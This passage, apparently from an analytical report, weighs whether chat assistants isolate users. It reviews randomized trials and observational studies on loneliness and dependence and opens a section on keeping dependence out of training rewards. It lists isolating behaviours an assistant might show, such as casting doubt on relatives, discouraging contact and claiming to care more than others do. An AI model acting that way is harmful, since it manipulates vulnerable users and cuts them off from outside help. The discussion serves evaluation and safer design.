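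Suppose an assistant has this effect on the woman although nobody intended it. One answer is that she is still isolated, because she has lost her sister's advice and her false belief about her brother will last just as long as if someone had planned it. Biderman's chart supports this use of the word. He headed the column of results "Effects (Purposes?)" and warned that the captors probably thought of their methods differently. He could identify isolation by its effect on the prisoner without knowing what the interrogator intended.

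One objection to saying that chatbots isolate people is that "isolation", in this context, implies an abuser. Stark described a person who dominates another, and a product with no wish to dominate anyone doesn't fit that description. A job on an oil rig also cuts people off from their friends, but it isn't considered abuse. Using the same word for chatbots and abusers could make chatbots seem more sinister than they are and make a violent husband's conduct seem like a design fault.

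In England and Wales, a person can be guilty of controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or relative without intending a serious effect, if they ought to know that the behaviour will have one. The offence doesn't cover software companies, but its standard is a sensible one to apply to them. A developer that has seen its assistant talk users out of confiding in their families, and keeps rewarding that behaviour, bears more blame than one that had no reason to suspect it. The claims against OpenAI for defective design, negligence and failure to warn also don't require proof that anyone meant to isolate a user, although the plaintiffs do allege deliberate design choices.

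"Isolating" is therefore a reasonable description of a chatbot's behaviour when it weakens outside checks, whatever caused the behaviour. The term "coercive control" applies only if someone is also using threats, punishment or surveillance to enforce the isolation.

### What an evaluator should look for

If the harm lies in losing outside checks, an evaluator should concentrate on moments when another person might enter the conversation. The following behaviours would be warning signs:

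1. The assistant attributes bad motives to a friend or relative without support from what the user has described.
2. It claims to understand or care about the user more than other people do.
3. It advises the user to hide a problem from someone who could safely help.
4. It dismisses a friend's objection without considering whether the friend is right.
5. It discourages the user from leaving the conversation to see someone.
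6. It never mentions other people, even when one of them is better placed to help.

An evaluator who simply counted these behaviours would make mistakes, because keeping away from a relative can be excellent advice. If a user is planning to leave a violent husband, the assistant should advise her not to tell him, and perhaps not to tell his mother. A test that penalised all such advice would penalise help that abused people need.

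A better test would use pairs of conversations that are identical except for the woman's sister. In one, the sister is blunt but kind, and in the other, she has threatened the woman and passes everything she hears to an abusive ex-husband. A good assistant should encourage contact in the first conversation and caution in the second. An isolating assistant would discourage contact in both. An assistant that recommended calling the sister in both would also fail, even though it would seem to support human relationships.

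The test should also include long conversations, since a model that behaves well in its first reply may behave differently after two hundred messages in which the user complains that nobody listens. Benchmarks that score only a few turns can catch an explicit insult to a relative, but they miss gradual changes, such as an assistant mentioning the user's sister in the first week and no longer mentioning her by the fourth.

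## What randomized trials found about loneliness, contact and dependence

An evaluator can read an assistant's replies to see whether it suggests that a user call her sister, but has to follow the user for weeks to learn whether she calls less often. Five trials followed people for that long and assigned chatbot use at random to rule out selection effects. In four, people talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day, with little measurable effect on their loneliness, though a warmer chatbot left them sadder when conversations ended. In the fifth, researchers took assistants away from established users, who became slightly less lonely and saw more people.

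### Text, voice and the minutes people chose

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

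The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Neither the mode nor the topic significantly affected any of these, even though the conversations differed between groups. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse in every group.

The finding about heavier users is observational, even though it comes from a randomized trial, because participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes. Selection could therefore explain it. The same caution applies to the finding that people who trusted the chatbot and felt socially drawn to it were more dependent on it.

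The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, from March 2025, drew stronger conclusions. It reported that voice seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence, compared with text, and that this advantage shrank among heavy users. Those comparisons adjusted for how long each person had used the chatbot, which can undo the benefit of randomization, because using voice or text may itself affect how long people talk.

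Suppose neither text nor voice affects loneliness, and 50 of the 100 people in each group are lonely. With text, the lonely people talk for ten minutes a day and the others for five. Voice is more entertaining, so everyone who gets it talks for ten. If a researcher compares only the people who talked for ten minutes, all 50 text users are lonely but only 50 of the 100 voice users are, so voice appears to halve loneliness even though it has no effect. Comparing all 100 people in each group correctly shows no difference, so the later version's finding of no significant effect is more reliable.

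Across all nine groups, people finished the four weeks slightly less lonely but also spending slightly less time with others. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, point out another limit of the trial, which is that it had no group without a chatbot. These changes may therefore have had nothing to do with GPT-4o. For example, people may have been busier that month.

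Participants also spent little time with the chatbot. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial. Ruth and Martin, who each talk to an assistant for an hour a night, would pass that total on their third evening.

### Five strengths of relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's personality instead. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a second list of numbers, called a steering vector, that pushes those representations towards relationship-seeking behaviour. If h is the model's internal state at some point and v the steering vector, then the altered state is

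h′ = h + λv

The researchers used five steering strengths (λ), ranging from −1, where the model is cold and formal, through 0, where it behaves as usual, to +1, where it is at its warmest and most self-disclosing. They preferred steering to written instructions because it gives finer control and participants can't talk the model out of its personality.

The 2,028 participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional matters or British policy debates, and to use a model that either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations. A separate sample of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

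Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. The researchers used these ratings to measure separation distress, which is only one part of emotional dependence. Distress was 6.04 points higher on a 100-point scale with relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) than with relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). It rose by about two points a week across the trial, faster with the relationship-seeking versions, and most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model.

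The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behavior. At the end of the month-long trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did so. The odds were twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once, which implies that about 28% of that group said goodbye, but people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Within the trial, goodbyes were on average about as common with cold versions of the model as with warm ones, so they are weaker evidence about warmth than the ratings of sadness.

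People initially found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. About half of this change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time. The warm versions' own rating fell only slightly, by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month.

Kirk and colleagues then looked for participants whose liking and wanting had diverged. They sorted participants by whether their liking for the model and their separation distress rose or fell over the month.

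| Separation distress | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Fell or did not develop | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% of people who wanted the model more while liking it less as showing signals of "dependency formation". That figure covers every version of the model, including the coldest. Distress, the measure of wanting, rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%, so 28% would show both by chance if the two changes were unrelated. The observed share is no higher than that, because liking and wanting tended to move in the same direction.

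The difference between versions is more informative. Compared with the relationship-avoiding version, the relationship-seeking one led to one more person fitting the dependency profile for every 23 users, or about four in every hundred. The result was only narrowly significant, because the researchers tested only for an increase, and a test for a change in either direction would have put it right at the usual threshold. The evidence was stronger for the combination of a warm model and emotional conversations, which produced one extra case for every 11 people compared with having neither.

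The researchers combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health and another for social health, which covered loneliness and social connection. Relationship-seeking made no difference to emotional health. Its estimated effect on social health was an improvement of 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. So a month of short conversations with a warm model is unlikely to have made people noticeably lonelier than a month with a cold one.

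This comparison can't show any effect that warm and cold models share. A sample of people who had only one conversation partly fills that gap. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended up in about the same emotional health as that sample, while people who discussed politics were slightly better off. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations kept people from benefiting from something else. That is possible, but the two samples may have differed from the start.

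Memory, one of the features criticised in the lawsuits against OpenAI, had few effects on how participants felt about the model, although they noticed when it remembered them. They also thought warm models knew them better, even when those models had no memory of earlier sessions. A month may be too short for memory to matter much, since the model had only a few hours of conversation to remember.

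### Where engagement and attachment peak

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked when the AI's warmth was set to λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because people found extravagant displays of emotion off-putting in a machine.

Because engagement and attachment peaked at the same version, a developer who tried all five and kept the most engaging would also have kept the one that produced the most attachment. Helpfulness ratings would have given the developer no reason to choose it, because people rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones. But the study measured engagement by ratings people gave after each session, and Chai's results suggest that the replies people rate highly can differ from the ones that bring them back.

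Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to see where existing products fall on this scale. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, a little over halfway between the default Llama model and the strength with the largest effects.

The trend fits the idea that developers are selecting for appeal, but it doesn't show why they made their models warmer. They may have been responding to users who asked for a friendlier tone. The measurement also relies on another language model's judgement of what counts as relationship-seeking.

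### A companion app compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to the chatbot Replika or, in the control group, playing word games such as Wordle. Both activities involve typing alone on a screen, so the comparison helps to separate the effect of a companion from that of a daily routine. Participants sent screenshots as proof and completed their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

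Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. After the first and second weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for connection, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was gone by the end of the third week.

The researchers interpret this as a temporary rise in people's wish to connect with others, which would fit the view that assistants stimulate human contact. But participants were asked whether they wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and a person who has started to miss a chatbot could agree with all three. The answers also don't show whether people felt a welcome interest in others or an uncomfortable need.

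People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to report that it had improved their relationships, and this link was strong by day 21. Yet they did not score higher on a separate questionnaire about their social health. Some users may believe that an app has improved their friendships when little has changed. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask users whether a companion has helped them, such as Maples and colleagues' survey of student Replika users.

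The follow-up tested whether the app had become a habit. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who replied (22%) had gone on using it for at least a few days. Among the Wordle players, 40 of 65 (62%) had kept playing. The higher rate for a word game suggests that continued use alone is not a sign of dependence.

These people had not sought out a companion, so the result can't show how the app affects those who do. The follow-up also didn't measure distress or loss of control. In an earlier five-week study that Guingrich and Graziano describe, people encouraged to talk to chatbots about personal matters became more attached to them, but not more dependent.

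### A supportive chatbot compared with a stranger

Using a chatbot may be no more harmful than playing word games and still be worse than talking with a person. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) compared chatbot and human contact among 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot called Sam or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers had instructed Sam to listen, validate feelings and show care.

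UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely. The chatbot, Sam, did no more to reduce loneliness than keeping a journal, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing. That fits the short-lived relief that De Freitas and colleagues found in their week-long experiment.

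*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so unkindness does not explain why it reduced loneliness less. Both groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day. Students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards other students, which led the researchers to suggest that people feel less lonely when they can also support someone else. The trial did not assign anyone to give more or less support, so this remains a guess about why the human partner helped.

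Some of the benefit may simply have come from gaining an acquaintance on campus. The paired students had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and a third of them exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can also mention a party or sit with you in a lecture. Gaining an acquaintance is a good reason to prefer people to chatbots, but it has little to do with how either of them writes.

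Most of the students were not very lonely to start with, and they had many people to meet at university. UBC quotes Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, as suggesting that AI companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults. For people who do have company available, the trial suggests that displacement could do harm even if the chatbot itself does not. A student who texts Sam instead of a classmate is no lonelier than before, but she misses the reduction in loneliness she would have gotten from texting the classmate.

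### Two weeks without an assistant

In the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, one group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. All 625 participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had done so for at least a month. A browser extension blocked 36 assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

The control group took a one-day break so that the study would look similar to both groups and its members would have less reason to guess what the researchers expected. The break was also meant to give them a reason to stay in the trial.

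Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group. This is a small difference, enough to move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The reported significance level implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

People in the two-week group also interacted with more people in person and felt better supported. In their daily diaries, the differences in how many people they talked to and how long they spent socialising both grew over the two weeks, though the average difference in socialising time was just short of statistical significance. They did not work any less, and their mood and general well-being did not change detectably.

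Two weeks after the break ended, the break group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. This estimate is larger than the earlier one, but the effect may not have grown, because the margins of error overlap heavily and only 442 people answered the later survey. It is also hard to explain why the difference lasted. People in the break group said they were using AI less than before, but among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. The break group may have kept up friendships they had revived during the break, or the records may be too noisy to show a real reduction.

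Participants' own explanations give some support to the argument from convenience. In 7.7% of the comments from the two-week group, people described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as recipes. In 18.8%, people described seeking more interaction, and in 9.2%, having more free time or fewer distractions. The largest group, 42.3%, reported little or no change. Only a minority therefore went back to asking other people for help, and some of the benefit may have come from spending less time on a screen.

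Uneven dropout could have biased the trial's result. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey of the main trial, compared with 74% of the control group. Those in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for keeping off AI, while the others could earn $5.71. If the control participants who left had been getting less lonely, their absence would exaggerate the benefit of the break. But to explain the whole effect, their loneliness must have fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations more than that of the control participants who stayed, assuming that dropouts from the two-week group were typical. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could explain part of the result.

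Zhao and colleagues also departed from their preregistered analysis, which would have compared loneliness only at the start and the end. Their main analysis includes every survey in between. They report that a start-to-end comparison, adjusted for dropouts, gave similar estimates. A bigger uncertainty is that participants necessarily knew they had given up ChatGPT. People who agreed to go without it for two weeks may have made a special effort to see friends, or may have noticed and reported more of the conversations they would have had anyway.

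### The five trials compared

| Trial | People | Comparison | Dose | Loneliness and contact | Attachment or dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Text or two kinds of voice, with three kinds of topic | About 5 minutes a day for 28 days | No significant effect of mode or topic | No significant effect of mode or topic |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, plus 1,506 with one conversation | Five strengths of relationship-seeking | 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | No effect of relationship-seeking on social health | Separation distress 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking AI |
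| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | Replika or word games | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days | No significant difference | 22% kept using Replika, and 62% kept playing |
| Li | 296 | A human peer, a supportive chatbot or a journal | Daily for 14 days | Only texting a peer reduced loneliness | Few kept using the chatbot |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 days or one day without AI | Removal of at least 15 minutes' use a day | Loneliness 0.10 lower after the break and 0.16 lower two weeks later, with more contact in person | No significant difference in problematic use two weeks later |

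The trials that gave people a chatbot seem to disagree with the one that took it away, but some of the disagreement may be only a matter of size. With groups of n₁ and n₂ people, a simple trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations. For the 78 Replika users and 77 word-game players who finished, that is 0.45. For two of the three modes in the trial by Fang and colleagues, with about 327 people each, it is 0.22. Taking account of people's initial scores improves these figures somewhat. But if Replika had made its users lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, the size of the change after the two-week break, the trial would probably have missed it.

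The trials also differ in what they compared. Two of them gave every participant a chatbot, so they could detect only differences between kinds of chatbot. If any convenient assistant reduces contact with other people, as the argument from convenience holds, all the groups in these trials would have lost contact equally, and comparing them would not reveal the loss. The three-week trial of flattering and neutral AI by Ibrahim and colleagues has the same limitation.

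### Why adding and removing an assistant can differ

The small size of the assigned doses only partly explains the different results. The assigned ten minutes a day for three weeks adds up to about three and a half hours. That equals two weeks of use at fifteen minutes a day, the least that anyone in the deactivation trial could have been used to. Many people in that trial probably used ChatGPT for much longer, yet the break reduced loneliness no more among those who used it for longer each day. The effect varied instead with how long they had had an account.

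What the conversations replaced may therefore matter more than how long they lasted. Suppose a person has *u* conversations a week with an assistant, and a share *d* of them would otherwise have involved someone else. If she loses the assistant, she could regain up to

d × u

human contacts a week. With 40 conversations and a share of 5%, that would be two. Now suppose researchers ask a different person to discuss British policy with a chatbot five times a week. She had no plans to raise it with her sister, so *d* is close to zero and the assigned conversations displace nothing. Both trials could then be right about the people they studied. An assigned conversation is an extra task, while an established habit has had time to take over occasions on which people used to ask each other for things.

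The finding about older accounts fits this explanation, although people who signed up for ChatGPT early may differ from later users in other ways. The finding also suggests that a trial of new users would have to last much longer than a month to detect displacement. By then, as Zhao and colleagues point out, researchers may struggle to find people who don't already use AI.

However, removing an assistant isn't simply the reverse of introducing one. A two-week break could overstate the effect, because people know it will end soon and may treat it as a challenge. It could also understate the effect. If the woman's sister stopped calling a year ago because nobody seemed to need her advice, two weeks without ChatGPT might not bring the calls back. The widening gap in daily contact somewhat supports the second possibility, but testing it would take a longer break.

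Most participants in the deactivation trial used ChatGPT for practical tasks. The trial's result is therefore evidence about convenience, and doesn't show that emotional dependence made anyone lonely or that ChatGPT had learned to keep people using it.

None of the five trials randomly assigned whether a model was rewarded for continued use. Researchers chose the voices, the steering strengths and Sam's instructions, so the results show how people respond to certain behaviours but not which behaviours such a reward would produce. In the trials that assigned chatbots, researchers also told people how often to use them, so a model that encouraged the woman to call her sister would have received almost the same number of visits as one that never mentioned the sister.

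## What observational studies of heavy use found

Martin, who talks to an assistant for an hour every night, would have stood out in a trial that assigned people a few minutes a day. Observational studies can include people like him, but they leave at least three possible explanations for a link between heavy use and loneliness:

- Cause: heavy use → less human company → loneliness
- Selection: loneliness, or the trouble behind it → heavy use
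- Loop: loneliness → heavy use → more loneliness → heavier use

If Martin's divorce left him lonely and he took up the assistant to fill his evenings, that is selection. If giving up the pub quiz then made him lonelier, and he talked to the assistant more as a result, his loneliness and his use are increasing each other. The two explanations predict different findings.

| Question | Cause | Selection | Loop |
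|---|---|---|---|
| Do lonely people later use chatbots more? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do heavy users later become lonelier? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does giving up the chatbot reduce loneliness? | Yes | No | Yes |

The deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues addressed the question about giving up ChatGPT and found a small effect, mostly among people who used it for practical tasks. Answering the other two questions requires studies that follow people over time.

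### Emotional use is rare even among heavy users

Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT, in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. The researchers did not read the conversations themselves. They concentrated on people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They counted people as heavy users if, on at least one day, they were among the 1,000 users who sent the most voice messages.

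Among about 6,000 heavy ChatGPT users who mainly spoke English, the majority showed most signs of emotional engagement in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so those who expressed the most affection may not be those who sought the most support. Because the ranking included only heavy users, the top tenth would be a much smaller share of all ChatGPT users.

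The team also received 4,076 survey responses in November 2024, 1,743 from heavy users and the rest from a random sample of people who used voice. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority in either group held these views. The software detected more emotional signs in the conversations of people who called ChatGPT a friend, which is some evidence that it was measuring something real.

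Over three months, the signs mostly stayed level or became less frequent, while a small group of users showed them more and more often. Users entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use, which may have been a bad day, so some decline was likely whatever ChatGPT did. The overall pattern is therefore weaker evidence against a loop for most people than it appears. Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the increase in the small group. The survey questions were mainly about how people saw ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether heavy users were lonelier than others.

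The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues measured participants' loneliness at the start. Phang and colleagues analysed the trial's conversations and found more signs of emotion among participants who had started out lonelier, as we would expect if lonelier people are more likely to turn to an assistant for emotional conversation.

### Four surveys in a year

Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents said they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for companionship or advice on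 a life decision.

Researchers usually analyse data like these with a cross-lagged model, which predicts loneliness (L) and chatbot use (U) at one survey from both of them at the survey before:

L₂ = aL₁ + bU₁ + chance variation

U₂ = cU₁ + dL₁ + chance variation

Because the equation for L₂ includes L₁, b measures whether heavier users end up lonelier than lighter users who started out equally lonely. Similarly, d measures whether lonelier people end up using chatbots more than less lonely people who started with the same level of use. A positive b supports the view that heavier use causes loneliness, and a positive d supports the view that lonelier people become heavier users. Both must be positive for use and loneliness to reinforce each other.

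When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, lonelier people went on to use chatbots more, and heavier use predicted greater loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but heavier use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

Reading b as the effect of chatbots requires strong assumptions, including that nothing outside the statistical model raises both use and later loneliness. HomeNet's repeated surveys had the same problem. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, relocations and other major events, and these did not predict increases in chatbot use. This makes an outside cause less likely, but a questionnaire can't list everything that might lead someone to use a chatbot, such as a quarrel with a brother.

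The gap between surveys also has to suit the effect. Surveys four months apart would miss loneliness that comes and goes within a fortnight.

The model also assumes, less obviously, that people's answers measure loneliness accurately. Suppose loneliness never changes and chatbots have no effect on it, but lonelier people use them more, with a correlation of 0.25. If 60% of the variation in people's answers reflects real differences in loneliness and the rest is noise, the model's estimate of b will be about 0.08 standard deviations instead of zero, because a person's chatbot use provides information about their loneliness that their noisy answer misses. If 90% of the variation is real, the estimate falls to about 0.025. Some versions of the model compare each person with their own average, which removes permanent differences between people, but the error returns if loneliness drifts slowly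 over the year.

So even if chatbots have no effect, a single question can suggest one that a better scale does not. Folk and Dunn's results have this pattern. Dunn offers another explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She thinks feelings of isolation change more easily than a person's settled sense of being connected to others, so a subtle effect would show up in the feelings. Both explanations are plausible, and she and Folk call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

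*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports mixed results from three surveys. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried a version of their model that separates out lasting differences between people, but it did not produce a usable estimate. The results may therefore partly reflect existing differences between students who find chatbots supportive and those who don't.

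### Companionship on Character.AI

Total use may be the wrong thing to measure if people use the same chatbot for different purposes. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. More intensive users reported higher well-being. But the 11.8% who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored 0.48 standard deviations lower on well-being than other users, and the gap was wider among those who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot.

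The result for intensity is less reassuring than it sounds because the scale covers both daily minutes and whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots. Cheerful, sociable people may find it easier to say they are proud. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) mentions that intensive users who took pride in the technology or found it meaningful scored well.

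People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, which fits selection. The link was small, at about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation in network size. It fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers judged companionship from people's descriptions of their relationship with chatbots, and there was no sign of it in chat logs, though only 237 people donated theirs. Network size also had no detectable link with how intensively people used chatbots.

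Surprisingly, single people were 5 points less likely than people with partners to name companionship as their main reason. Non-binary users were 18 points more likely than women to do so, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may reflect a lack of offline support.

About half of all participants used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" for their chatbots, more than four times the share who gave companionship as their main reason for using them. A company that asked users for their main reason would therefore miss most of those who were looking for companionship.

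Zhang and colleagues then published a longer study in September 2026, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were using them more for companionship and confiding in them more at the follow-up. They were also more likely to still be using Character.AI, and each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with nearly double the odds. Much in the example of Refer and Hold depended on whether dependent users leave sooner. The more intensive users in this study stayed longer, but intensity isn't the same as dependence, and using chatbots for companionship made no detectable difference to whether people stayed.

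### Does lost company explain lower well-being?

The longer study concludes that sustained use goes with lower well-being mainly because heavy users spend less time with other people. This is a mediation claim, meaning that one thing affects another by way of a third. To estimate such an effect, researchers multiply two associations. For intensity, the association with time spent in person was −0.17, and the association between that time and well-being was 0.14. So

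−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

By this route, someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive would have well-being 0.02 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th.

Even this small figure depends on the assumption that chatbot use came first, then the loss of company, then the fall in well-being. All three were measured in the follow-up survey. The researchers adjusted for people's well-being a year earlier, but they hadn't asked at that time how much time people spent with others. Someone who became depressed during the year might then have withdrawn from friends and turned to chatbots, which would produce the same numbers. Someone who already saw few people at the start might also appear to have lost company because of the chatbot.

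The team tried to deal with the timing by simulating how much people used chatbots between the surveys. But each simulated value was a mix of a person's two real answers, sometimes with random noise added, so the simulation couldn't show what happened in between. The negative association with well-being weakened as the mix gave more weight to the first answer. This pattern would appear if people used chatbots more when they felt low, but a short-lived effect of chatbot use on well-being would look similar.

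The estimates don't support the word "mainly" either. The association between intensity and well-being was −0.08 before the researchers adjusted for time with other people and −0.06 afterwards, so three-quarters of it remained. The smaller figure was no longer statistically significant, which may be why they treat the association as largely explained.

Dropout adds further doubt. Nearly 63% of participants did not complete the follow-up, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. At the start of the study, those who returned had tended to use chatbots less intensively and have lower well-being than those who did not, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for the missing people. The two Character.AI studies may also share participants, since the same team recruited from the same website, so they shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

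The findings are consistent with displacement and give a reason to test for it. A third survey, with time spent with others in person measured every time, would make the order of events much clearer.

### Replika users and their matched controls

Another way to reduce selection is to compare users with similar people who never took up a chatbot. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, did this with Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 Replika users. They estimated how likely each person was to take up the app, compared users with non-users who had been about equally likely to do so, and calculated

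effect = (users after − users before) − (controls after − controls before)

Subtracting the controls' change matters because social life was changing anyway. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio recordings in which the number of words people spoke each day fell by an average of 338 a year between 2005 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Researchers who followed only chatbot users could easily attribute such a decline to chatbots.

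After they started using Replika, users wrote more about other people and expressed more emotion, and their posts became more readable. They also expressed more grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts than the controls did. In interviews, 15 users described emotional support and possible over-reliance.

This is better evidence than a single survey, because permanent differences between the groups cancel out. But the comparison is valid only if, without Replika, users' posts would have changed in the same way as the controls' posts. The rise in grief gives reason to doubt this. Someone whose partner has just died may download Replika and start writing about grief on Reddit, while a control with similar earlier posts has suffered no such loss. Matching can't correct for an event that wasn't reflected in the earlier posts. Joining a community of Replika users might also lead people to write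 about feelings they already had.

### When adjusting for social support hides an effect

In a University of Michigan survey of 463 adults, people who felt more intimacy with chatbots were lonelier, but the link disappeared once the analysis included social support. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes similarly found that chatbot use did not directly predict loneliness among 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Their model explained about half of the variation in loneliness with factors that included neuroticism, social network size and problematic use.

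Selection would produce these results. People with little social support are lonely and also turn to chatbots, so loneliness and chatbot use are not linked among people with equal support.

They don't rule out displacement, however. Suppose Martin lost his friends from the quiz because of his nightly conversations with the chatbot, and losing them made him lonely. If researchers compare him only with people who have equally few friends, he will look no lonelier than they are, and the chatbot will seem harmless. Adjusting for support is right if the lack of support came first but not if the chatbot caused it, and a single survey can't show which happened. Adjusting for problematic use raises the same difficulty, since problematic use may be one way heavy use makes people lonelier.

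These studies provide stronger evidence that lonely or distressed people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely or distressed. Folk and Dunn found on both of their measures that lonelier people later used chatbots more, but their evidence that chatbot use leads to later loneliness depends on one question. The study of Chinese adolescents also found that distress came before dependence, not after it. The two effects could still reinforce each other, and the deactivation trial suggests that assistants contribute to loneliness, at least among established users. These studies can't establish what share of heavy users' loneliness chatbots cause. Estimates of harm that try to account for people's earlier state are small, but they are averages and could hide larger harm to a few people.

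### Which users seem most at risk

The people who appear worst off use chatbots mainly for companionship, use them intensively and confide in them a great deal. This finding comes mostly from one survey of Character.AI users, so it may not apply to people who confide in ChatGPT between work tasks. It also doesn't show that chatbots made these people unhappy. A bereaved man who talks to a chatbot every night, for example, may be very unhappy but would be even unhappier without it.

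The evidence that people with few friends are also more vulnerable is weaker. Stanford HAI reports that intensive use was associated with poor well-being among people with small networks, especially if they wanted companionship. The paper itself found that people with small networks had lower well-being, but no evidence that using chatbots for companionship changed that link. Isolated people may well be more vulnerable because they have fewer outside checks on what a chatbot tells them, though they may also have less company to lose.

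How someone uses a chatbot probably matters as much as who they are. In an experiment by Dunn and colleagues, people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to then have it with the real person. A shy user who rehearsed a call to his sister with a chatbot might belong to every risk group above and still end up with more human contact.

Dunn says it is unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which a starving person should eat if there is nothing else but shouldn't substitute for better food. Folk and Dunn surveyed only adults, as did both Character.AI studies, so they provide no evidence about teenagers.

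## How to write non-dependence into a training objective

A non-dependence objective is a reward term, constraint or training rule meant to stop training from rewarding an assistant for its users' dependence. It should give Hold less reward than Refer without penalising an assistant that people use just as often because it is good at its job. Most of the candidates come from research on recommender systems, shopping advice and coding, so applying them to a woman who writes every night about her brother takes some guesswork.

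### Leaving continued use out of the reward

The simplest objective ignores messages, visits and subscriptions:

reward = q

where q is a rating of how much the reply helped. The company also has to stop choosing between finished versions by comparing return visits, since that choice can restore the incentive.

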